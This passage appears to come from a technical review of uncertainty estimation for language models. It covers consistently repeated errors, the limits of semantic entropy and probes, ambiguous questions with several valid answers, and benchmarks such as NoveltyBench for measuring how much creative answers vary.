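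A popular misconception is only one source of errors that affect every sample. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also mentions memorised rules of thumb and, on multiple-choice tests, a tendency to pick the option in a certain position.

### How often models repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected one greedy answer to each question and 15 more sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if an entailment model classified all 16 answers as equivalent, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

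The number of errors counted as consistent depends on the settings. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and the wrong token has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. Fifteen samples would all repeat it 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability rises to 0.99, and all fifteen would repeat it 83% of the time. Some of these errors would count as inconsistent at the higher temperature. Mistakes by the entailment model also lower the count, since wrongly judging just one of the 120 pairs different removes an error from it.

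Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models get larger, self-consistent errors therefore make up more of their mistakes, so resampling can catch a smaller share.

Even when all of a model's samples agree, the answer can often be wrong. *Semantic Energy* reports results for questions on which all of a model's samples had the same meaning. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 25% of these questions in TriviaQA and 44% in a set of Chinese factual questions. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a model from Baidu, the figures were 14% and 23%.

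Ding analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who asked models each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them, although the two models had similar overall accuracy. In a separate comparison, asking the mini model to reason step by step reduced the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

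The participants wrote their own prompts, so the study also shows that new wording often doesn't correct an error. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested it, though that was only two or three people per question on average. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options, which a tester can easily check by shuffling them between samples. The 48% figure comes from a 2025 model on very hard questions, so it is a poor estimate for current models or easier questions.

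### How detectors do on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and question source. Both sets had the same correct answers and the same number of wrong ones, but the wrong answers were all inconsistent in one set and all self-consistent in the other. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sources.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
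|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), the model's verdict on its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question source | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question source | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition. If every error has an entropy of 0 and one right answer in ten has a higher entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, because the errors look slightly more certain than the right answers. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. This suggests that such errors resemble right answers inside the model as well as in its output.

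TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, produces a similar gap. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy on four models, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes. The probes had an easier task than a deployed detector would, because they read right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark instead of the model's own. The comparison may also be unfair to semantic entropy, which depends only on the question. If the researchers scored it on the same pairs of answers, it would have given the right and wrong answers to each question the same score.

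In a long answer, a model can also assign high confidence to a false claim because of what it has already written. If it writes in a biography that a violinist played in an orchestra she never joined, it may go on to describe her tours with that orchestra. *Reliability Scales Inversely* compares the first false claim in each series of consecutive false claims with the later ones, using long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The later claims had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy, and there were nearly four times as many (10,900 versus 2,858). A false claim also made the next one more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest model and 1.71 for the largest.

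This is a reason to check claims that build on an earlier doubtful one, even if they look certain. It doesn't show how many false claims a detector would miss, because the comparison includes no true ones. If entropy also falls for true claims later in a text, the ranking of true and false claims might hardly change.

### The charge that these methods only cluster

In their ICML paper *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole approach rests on a category error, because the usual measures of a model's uncertainty are just unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without correct labels. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly. The soft count of meanings by Lin and colleagues clusters them using the eigenvalues of a graph. Chen, Da and colleagues argue that P(True) also clusters, but inside the model, by testing whether an answer falls in a region of high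 confidence.

Measuring how tight and well separated clusters are doesn't show whether they match anything real. The same holds for sampled answers. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia gets the same semantic entropy as one that always names Canberra. A better judge, a better estimator or more samples can't solve this, because the samples don't contain the information needed to tell which answer is true.

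A detector can get a high AUROC from the many easy cases in which right answers agree and wrong ones scatter, yet still miss the errors on which samples agree. But a user acts on one particular answer, and if that answer is a confident falsehood, a low uncertainty score gives the user a reason to trust it. Chen, Da and colleagues therefore ask how many errors a detector catches when it may raise false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Semantic entropy would catch no unanimous errors under that limit, because flagging an entropy of 0 would also flag every unanimous right answer.

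They also show that the measures disagree about which questions are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, they listed the 10% with the highest uncertainty by each measure. Of the questions on either the semantic entropy list or the P(True) list, only 8% were on both, compared with about 5% for two random lists.

One objection is that uncertainty should measure what a model believes, so a model that firmly believes a falsehood should get a low uncertainty score. Chen, Da and colleagues accept that such a measure is useful for research but not as a safeguard. They note that researchers already evaluate uncertainty measures against correct answers, which makes sense only if the measures are supposed to track truth.

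Two years earlier, Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford had claimed only to detect confabulations and had written that their method "does not guarantee factuality". In the University of Oxford's news release about the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

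The two sides agree on which errors resampling misses but still dispute how many it detects. Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations must be a main kind of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could also detect other kinds. That inference was reasonable for the models they tested, but the counts by Tan and colleagues suggest that it gets weaker as models grow.

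The word "just" in the position paper's title goes too far. A score computed without correct labels can still carry information about truth if wrong answers vary more than right ones, and on short factual questions they usually do. The argument about P(True) is also weak, because its evidence is a plot in which the hidden states for high and low P(True) lie in different regions, and one would expect that of almost any score computed from hidden states. P(True) did clearly better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, so the two can't be measuring the same thing.

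### Comparing several models

If a model's errors come from its own training, a different model may not share them. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divide a total of 40 samples equally among several models, pool the answers, and then compute the vote and the entropy as usual.

Suppose three models are repeatedly asked for the capital of Australia, and none of them ever changes its answer. If one outputs "Sydney" and two output "Canberra", the entropy across their answers is 0.64 and the majority vote is right. If two output "Sydney" and one outputs "Canberra", the entropy is still 0.64, but the vote is wrong. If all three output "Sydney", the entropy is 0, as it was with one model.

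Till and colleagues tested teams drawn from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member did when all 40 samples came from it. The average gain over the best member was only 1.8% for AUROC and 1.3% for accuracy. The average gain over the median member was 5.6% and 3.7%, which is a fairer comparison for an operator who doesn't know which model is best for the task. Among teams of similarly capable models that could also be weak, 68% beat their best member's AUROC.

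This remedy depends on models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 9.6% includes questions that Llama got right, whereas the 87% covers only models that answered incorrectly, on a multiple-choice test with few wrong options. A second model therefore helps mainly when it answers correctly, and may well repeat the mistake when it doesn't.

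*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. On questions about Colombian law, the majority answer from 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone didn't show which one. Till and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for specialist questions, where several models that share a mistake can outvote the one with knowledge of the subject.

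### Looking inside the model

*Semantic Energy* uses the scores that a model gives to tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The softmax keeps only the differences between scores. Two tokens with scores of 20 and 15 get the same probabilities as two with scores of 10 and 5, namely 0.993 and 0.007. The method assumes that the lost height carries information, because a model tends to produce higher scores on material it has trained on extensively. Its uncertainty for an answer in cluster C is

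U = −(1/n) Σ (1/Tᵢ) Σ zᵢₜ

where n is the number of samples, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in sample i, and zᵢₜ is the score of its token t. The outer sum covers the samples in C. When all samples agree, U is simply their average score with the sign reversed.

On unanimous questions, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.50, this measure had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. The improvement is real but too small for a safeguard, because a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers would still accept 80% to 88% of the wrong ones. The assumption behind the measure is also weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Standard training doesn't directly fix the height of the scores, so any link between that height and the model's knowledge is a side effect of how engineers initialise and regularise the model.

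Probes do better on repeated errors, but they need examples labelled for correctness. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy instead misses the same errors that semantic entropy does. Cho and colleagues found that a simple rule works about as well as a trained classifier. The rule averages the hidden states of right and wrong answers separately, then checks which average is closer to the hidden state of a new answer. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full data.

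A probe may also fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, little better than guessing on average. Training on several sets raised AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. On ordinary questions, probes had no clear advantage over asking the model itself whether an answer was true. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on those three sets, and the averaging rule scored 0.91 to 0.97.

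Tan and colleagues combine a probe with a second model, the verifier. They give the verifier the question and the first model's answer, train another probe on the verifier's hidden state, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other question source, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for those trained on the same one. The method adds little computation because the verifier only processes one answer and generates nothing.

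Much of the gain may come from the verifier's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden state. Still, two verifiers with only 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.825 to 0.836 and 0.845. Outsiders cannot use Semantic Energy or probes to check a closed model.

### Checking against outside evidence

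Chen, Da and colleagues would rather check each claim in an answer against a source outside the model, such as a search engine, a database or, for mathematics, the proof checker Lean. Of the remedies discussed here, only this one could expose an error shared by every available model. It works only if the source covers the claim and is correct, and if whoever compares the two reads the source properly. For example, a website that repeats the misconception about Sydney would be no better as a check than another model that had learned it.

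The position paper doesn't measure how much such checking helps. In the experiment with Llama 2 7B described earlier, adding a passage that contained the answer tripled the model's accuracy. This is a rough upper limit, because a real search won't always find such a passage.

Operators who can't check every answer should still check some unanimous ones, because checking only high-entropy answers would miss errors like "Sydney". They should choose some according to how much harm an error would do, and also draw a random sample to estimate how often unanimous answers to their own users' questions are wrong.

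| Observation | What one may conclude | What one may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ten out of ten samples agree | The model would probably repeat this answer (at least 74% of the time, with 95% confidence) | The answer is true |
| Samples contradict each other on a question with one correct answer | At least one is wrong, so the answer needs checking | The most common answer is right |
| Samples differ on an open request | The model has more than one answer to offer | Any of the answers is faulty |
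| Several models agree | The answer is not peculiar to one model | Independent sources have confirmed it |
| Several models disagree on a question with one correct answer | At least one model is wrong | The majority is right |
| Unanimous answers were 95% accurate on a labelled test set | About 95% should be right on similar questions with the same model and settings | A particular answer is safe, or another model will do as well |

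## Telling an ambiguous question from an ignorant model

Disagreement between samples shows an error only if the question has one correct answer. A model asked "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" may answer Sterling Holloway in one sample and Scarlett Johansson in another. Both are right, because Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Johansson did in the 2016 one. But if a model alternated between two hormones when asked which one people with type 1 diabetes lack, the disagreement would show a lack of knowledge, because that question has only one correct answer.

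### Two sources of spread

Statisticians use *aleatoric uncertainty* for spread that comes from the question or the world, and *epistemic uncertainty* for spread that comes from a model's lack of knowledge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, since no extra context or training data would improve on a prediction of 50% heads. A question to a language model has aleatoric uncertainty if it has several valid answers. Better training or a good source could remove epistemic uncertainty.

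By the survey's definition, more information cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. This holds for the coin but not for the snake question, which the user can clarify by naming the film. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) says the two-way division may be a useful foundation but is too crude for language models. In practice, one has to split aleatoric uncertainty again into ambiguity, as in the snake question, and a free choice between valid answers, as in "Name one Spanish-speaking country".

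### Why entropy cannot separate them

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare a model's probabilities p with a true distribution p* over the valid answers. They measure the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*ᵢ ln(p*ᵢ / pᵢ)

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to answers that deserve more. The entropy of p* measures the aleatoric uncertainty, and the divergence measures the epistemic part. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time.

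| True distribution | Model's entropy | Aleatoric part | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers valid, half each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only one answer valid | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The model's samples look the same in both rows, but the model is perfect in the top row and guessing in the bottom row.

Entropy works on ordinary trivia because p* has all its probability on one answer, so the error is −ln of the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so the error must be large. Low entropy is less conclusive, because a model that puts 0.9 on one answer has an error of 0.11 if that answer is right and at least 2.3 if it is wrong. Tomov and colleagues can prove only that a model with a low average error is seldom confidently wrong.

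Both links fail when several answers may be valid. For any distribution a model produces over K answers, the true distribution could be identical, making the error 0, or could put all its probability on the model's least probable answer, making the error at least ln K. No formula that uses only the output distribution can tell these cases apart, however many samples the tester draws. Pooling several models has the same problem. If three models each put all their probability on a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, yet their pooled distribution is exactly right if all three answers are equally valid. The proof doesn't cover methods that use other evidence, such as the wording of the question.

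### A test with known answer distributions

Testing this requires questions whose true answer distribution is known. Tomov and colleagues estimated this distribution, p*, by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each valid answer together with the question's keywords, using an entailment model to check that the passage states the fact. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. They applied this method to two existing question sets, producing MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553.

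The table gives the range over six versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each figure is the chance that a score ranks two questions in the order of the model's true error, so it can be read like an AUROC. The bottom row pools three models.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
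| Linear probe on the hidden state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All four fell most of the way to chance. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores even pointed the wrong way, because a model that understands such a question well should give widely varied answers.

The result depends on treating Wikipedia's frequencies as the truth. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model would converge to the frequencies in its training data, and that Wikipedia is a reasonable stand-in for that data. Counts from a second collection of web text gave similar distributions. They acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach these frequencies as training data grows.

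More seriously, users often don't need a model to match the frequencies. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time has an error of about 0.9 by this measure, even though all its answers are correct. A model that names the wrong hormone half the time has a lower error, 0.69. The near-chance figures therefore show that entropy is a poor guide to how closely a model matches a reference distribution, but not that it fails to detect wrong answers when a question has several right answers.

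### What an ambiguity label adds

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well six uncertainty scores detect wrong answers. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid reference. The scores were semantic entropy, Semantic Energy, the probability of the answer, two scores that combine probabilities with similarity between samples, and one based on repeated prompting. They report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 if refusing the questions with the highest scores helps no more than refusing at random, and 1 if the score ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

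On AmbigQA, a set of real search questions with human labels for ambiguity, five of the six scores predicted Qwen3-14B's errors clearly better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. The sixth, based on repeated prompting, was useless on both. Semantic entropy, for example, had a PRR of 0.54 on unambiguous questions and 0.30 on ambiguous ones. So ambiguity makes most of the scores considerably worse at predicting errors, but not useless. On TriviaQA the gap was small, with 0.79 against 0.78 for all six scores combined.

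Staliūnaitė and colleagues then gave the error predictor an ambiguity label. One version trains two predictors, for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and uses the label to choose between them. If the label is itself a prediction, such as a 53% chance of ambiguity, the system mixes the two results in that proportion. These are the PRRs for Qwen3-14B:

| Evidence | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
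| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| With reference labels | 0.471 | 0.673 |
| With predicted labels | 0.513 | 0.759 |
| All six scores | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| With reference labels | 0.575 | 0.788 |
| With predicted labels | 0.571 | 0.795 |

It is odd that predicted labels often help more than the labels they are meant to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes or no. But the classifier behind the predictions seems to use further measurements of the samples and the model's internal state, which may be informative about errors as well as ambiguity. The repeated-prompting score supports this suspicion. On TriviaQA, predicted labels raised its PRR from 0.20 to 0.57, while reference labels left it at 0.20. The rows with reference labels are therefore the better estimate of what knowing about ambiguity is worth, and the gain there is modest.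 (On TriviaQA the reference labels come from another language model, so they are imperfect too.)

The gains are much larger on a third set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, with PRRs near 0.97. These gains mean little, because the grading accepted both "yes" and "no" for the ambiguous questions, so a label of "ambiguous" guaranteed a right answer.

Ambiguity was hard to predict. Across five models, the classifier's AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. With Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy alone reached only 0.54, and nearly all the useful information came from hidden states, which outsiders cannot access in a closed model. The classifier gave "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" a 53% chance of being ambiguous (the answer can be 256, or 21 if one counts only until the difficulty stops increasing), and it gave a question about the number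 of lines in a sonnet a 44% chance.

Some of the difficulty comes from faulty labels. Tang and colleagues found that AmbigQA lists "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous, with separate rewrites for 2014, 2016 and 2017. But "latest" allows only one answer at a time, so a classifier should not learn to predict this label.

### Rewriting the question in each reading

Since the output distribution for one prompt doesn't contain the answer, the obvious move is to change the prompt. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, do so in two steps:

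1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, each of which settles on one reading.
2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times, and the tester compares the spread between readings with the spread within them.

The entropy of the pooled answers is the sum of two parts. The within part is the average entropy of the answers to each clarified question. The between part, called the mutual information, is the rest. Suppose a question asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, which can mean the largest by population or by area, and a model answers each version ten times.

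| By population | By area | Pooled | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico 10 | Argentina 10 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mexico 8, Argentina 2 | Argentina 8, Mexico 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Mexico 5, Argentina 5 | Mexico 5, Argentina 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The pooled entropy is 0.69 in every row. All of the spread comes from the question's ambiguity in the top row and from the model in the bottom row, where it hasn't learned either answer.

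In tests with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions, the between part detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.55 for both semantic entropy and asking the model whether the question was ambiguous. When Hou and colleagues used the rewrites supplied with the dataset instead of generated ones, the AUROC rose to 0.90. This figure is an upper limit, since people had already worked out which questions were ambiguous, but it suggests that finding the readings is the weak step. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after you read a Wikipedia page or two. On a second set with deliberately obvious ambiguities, generated clarifications reached 0.81. Newer models may well write better clarifications than GPT-3.5.

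*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two steps but replaces the clusters with graded similarities between embeddings, and reports better detection of both ambiguity and errors. One of its examples is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", where "who" can refer to a team or a player.

The within part measures ignorance only when ambiguity is the sole reason a question has several valid answers. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has a single reading, so sampling Peru, Chile and Spain raises the within part and makes a well-informed model look ignorant. A within part of 0 doesn't prove knowledge either, because a model can repeat one wrong answer for each reading.

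### CircleClar on the *Jungle Book* question

Tang and colleagues argue that ambiguity also depends on which model answers. The *world ambiguity* of the snake question is the number of correct answers it allows, which is two. Its *model ambiguity* is the number of those answers that a particular model has learned. A model that has learned about both films could give either answer, but one that has learned only about the 2016 film has only one answer to give.

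They set three requirements for a clarification. It must have exactly one answer, that answer must also be valid for the original question, and two clarifications with the same answer count as equivalent. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" has one answer but fails the second requirement, because it asks about Mowgli and the original question asks about the snake. If every valid answer has a clarification, the requirements pair each answer with one group of equivalent clarifications, so one can go from an answer to a clarification and back.

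CircleClar uses this round trip to find out which answers a model knows. On the snake question it would work as follows:

1. The model lists all plausible answers, six times over. Suppose that the combined list contains Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and Ben Kingsley, who voiced the panther in the 2016 film.
2. For each name, the model writes a clarified question that should have that name as its only answer. Holloway leads to a question about the 1967 film. Johansson and Kingsley both lead to questions about the snake in the 2016 film.
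3. The model answers each clarified question ten times, without being told the name.
4. A name stays if it is the most common answer and appears at least six times out of ten. Holloway and Johansson come back and stay. Kingsley's question returns Johansson, so he drops out.

The model ambiguity is then two. However, the round trip doesn't enforce the second requirement. If the model had written a question about the panther, it would have answered "Kingsley" ten times, and Kingsley would have stayed on the list. The prompt tells the model not to change the kind of answer the question asks for, but asking for the panther's voice actor instead of the snake's doesn't change it.

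Tang and colleagues tested four models on AmbigQA, a corrected set of 100 questions and a set of ambiguous database requests. CircleClar recovered the known answers best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Its main strength is leaving out wrong answers. On the corrected set with the small model Qwen3-4B, 64% of the answers it kept were right on average, compared with 40% for clarification ensembling adapted to the same task. The advantage faded with larger models. With GPT-5.5, the two methods had similar precision (81% and 79%), but clarification ensembling found 85% of the known answers, while CircleClar, which cannot recover an answer missing from its initial list, found only 68%.

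CircleClar also did best overall at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for the model, while most competing methods were close to guessing. The comparison somewhat favours CircleClar, because the reference labels come from almost the same test it uses, while the competing methods target world ambiguity. To decide which answers a model "knows", Tang and colleagues asked that model each human-checked clarification ten times and required nine matching answers (eight for database requests).

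The method requires many calls to the model. Three candidates take 39, not counting any calls to group and compare the answers. Like ordinary resampling, it also accepts a false answer if the model reproduces it reliably.

### Where each kind of score fails

Goloburda and colleagues tested 20 uncertainty scores on sets of three matched questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers and one with a missing detail. The table shows the PRRs of four of these scores, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The last column mixes ambiguous questions with single-answer ones. A model gets an ambiguous question right only if it asks for the missing detail or declines to answer.

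| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | With ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Density | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Semantic Density measures how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the model's main answer, so it gives a lower score when that probability is spread over several good answers. Semantic entropy performs only slightly worse in the middle column but collapses on MAQA*, probably because the targets differ. Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer, while Tomov and colleagues measure the distance from Wikipedia's frequencies. The middle-column result is the relevant one for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers.

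When a question is ambiguous, a model often picks one reading and repeats it, so the samples agree and the entropy is low. It may also give a generic reply that suits several readings. Asking the model to state its confidence helped most with these questions, particularly for Qwen2.5 14B, where this method's PRR of 0.56 was the best of all 20 scores. With the smaller Llama, the PRR was only 0.37. No score was best in every setting.

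The models almost never responded with a question about the missing detail. Llama did so on 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, Qwen on 0.7% and Gemma on none. These rates probably understate what the models can do, because the prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer.

### When to answer, list, ask or abstain

Tang and colleagues base a simple policy on the number of answers a model knows: abstain if there are none, answer if there is one, and ask the user if there are two or more. In most settings, CircleClar chose the right action more reliably than a model that was simply told to choose. But the policy doesn't distinguish between several correct answers to one reading of a question and answers to different readings. If a user asked for any Spanish-speaking country and the model knew Peru and Chile, the policy would have the model ask which one they meant. A better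 rule would use both the possible readings of the question and how much the answers vary within each reading.

| Readings | Answers within a reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One | Agree | Answer |
| One | Differ, and each is valid | Give one, or list several if the user needs the range |
| Two or three | Agree within each reading but differ between readings | Give each answer with its reading |
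| Many | Differ between readings | Ask which one the user means |
| Any number | Differ, though only one can be right | Look the answer up or abstain |

The second and last rows can have identical entropies, so the system has to decide from the question itself whether more than one answer can be correct. It can also check each candidate separately, for example by asking "Is Peru a Spanish-speaking country?" and "Is Chile a Spanish-speaking country?" Both can be answered yes, but two different birth years for one person cannot both be right.

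Asking the user to clarify takes an extra turn, so when the answers are short it is usually quicker to give both, as in "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film, Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one." Asking makes more sense if the answers are long, if acting on the wrong one would do harm, or if there are too many readings to list, as with "Who is the president of this country?", which has well over a hundred.

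A model that knows only one of the answers should also state which interpretation it fits, although the simple policy doesn't require this. If it replies only "Scarlett Johansson", a user who meant the 1967 film will believe something false, whereas "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" lets that user notice the wrong film and ask again.

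## Measuring whether creative answers vary enough

When someone asks for a poem, a slogan or a cat's name, the problem to look for is too little variation. Ten sampled answers may express the same idea in different words, in which case a user who asks for another suggestion gets nothing new. The tester has to count the different ideas in the answers and estimate how many one could reasonably expect.

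### One idea in different words

Here are three invented answers to "Write a metaphor about time":

- Time is a river that carries us all.
- The years flow past like water to the sea.
- Time is a thief that robs us all.

The first two express the same idea but share no words, while the first and third share six of their ten distinct words. Word overlap is therefore as misleading for creative answers as for factual ones.

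Embeddings can capture the relation between a river and flowing water. But they also reflect topic, length, tone and format, which answers to the same prompt tend to share even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of 100 responses to each of 15 open-ended prompts. They tested how well the cosine similarity between two responses' embeddings predicted whether the responses had the same label. The median AUROC was 0.73, so similarity is only a modest guide to shared ideas.

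Idea labels are the most direct measure of what the user cares about. Their weakness is that someone has to decide how finely to separate ideas, such as whether "time is a tide" is a new idea or a variant of "time is a river."

A tester can also choose tasks in which style hardly matters. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 language models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. The tests asked for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, a chain of words in which each prompts the next, and ten unrelated nouns. The answers are short lists, so shared habits of phrasing have little effect. The models' answers still resembled each other much more than the people's did, even when the comparison included only one model per family. This is good evidence that the similarity extends to content, though results from such short answers may not hold for longer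 writing such as stories.

### The effective number of answers

Entropy is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into an *effective number of answers*:

N = exp(H)

This is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. Suppose a model suggests ten names for a grey cat.

| How the ten names divide | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1.0 |
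| 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 7, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 3, 3, 2 and 2 | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| All different | 2.30 | 10.0 |

The third and fourth rows both contain four names, but in the third row one name dominates, and the effective number is lower.

The effective number can still hide a dominant answer. If 80% of the answers contain one idea and twenty other ideas appear in 1% each, the effective number is 3.0, the same as for three equally common ideas, even though most users get the same idea. Testers should therefore report the *top share*, the percentage of answers with the most common idea, next to the effective number.

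Both figures need a baseline for comparison. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports an effective number of categories for models and people answering the same questions about emotions. For the United States, the averages were 2.79 for models and 4.94 for people. Those questions aren't creative, but they show how a human baseline helps readers interpret the number. Sample sizes have to match, because the effective number for ten answers can't exceed ten.

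### NoveltyBench

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, including "Tell me a riddle" and "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

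The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a DeBERTa model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The model agreed with the human labels 79% of the time (an appendix gives 71%). A greedy algorithm then groups ten answers per prompt, comparing each new answer with a random member of every existing group. Because the model often disagrees with the human labels, the number of groups for any one prompt is only a rough estimate.

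The benchmark's second score, utility, combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8. For k answers,

U = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ

where the sum covers only answers that differ from all earlier ones, and uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences, supplies the quality scores. If a model gives the same answer ten times and that answer rates an 8, its utility is 1.8. If the second answer is also new and just as good, the utility is 3.2.

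| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't cover newer models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family often vary less. The Gemma 2 results fit this pattern well, with 5.66, 3.25 and 3.03 different answers from the smallest model to the largest. The Llama results are less regular. The 405-billion-parameter model varied more than the 70-billion-parameter model, and the sizes come from different releases.

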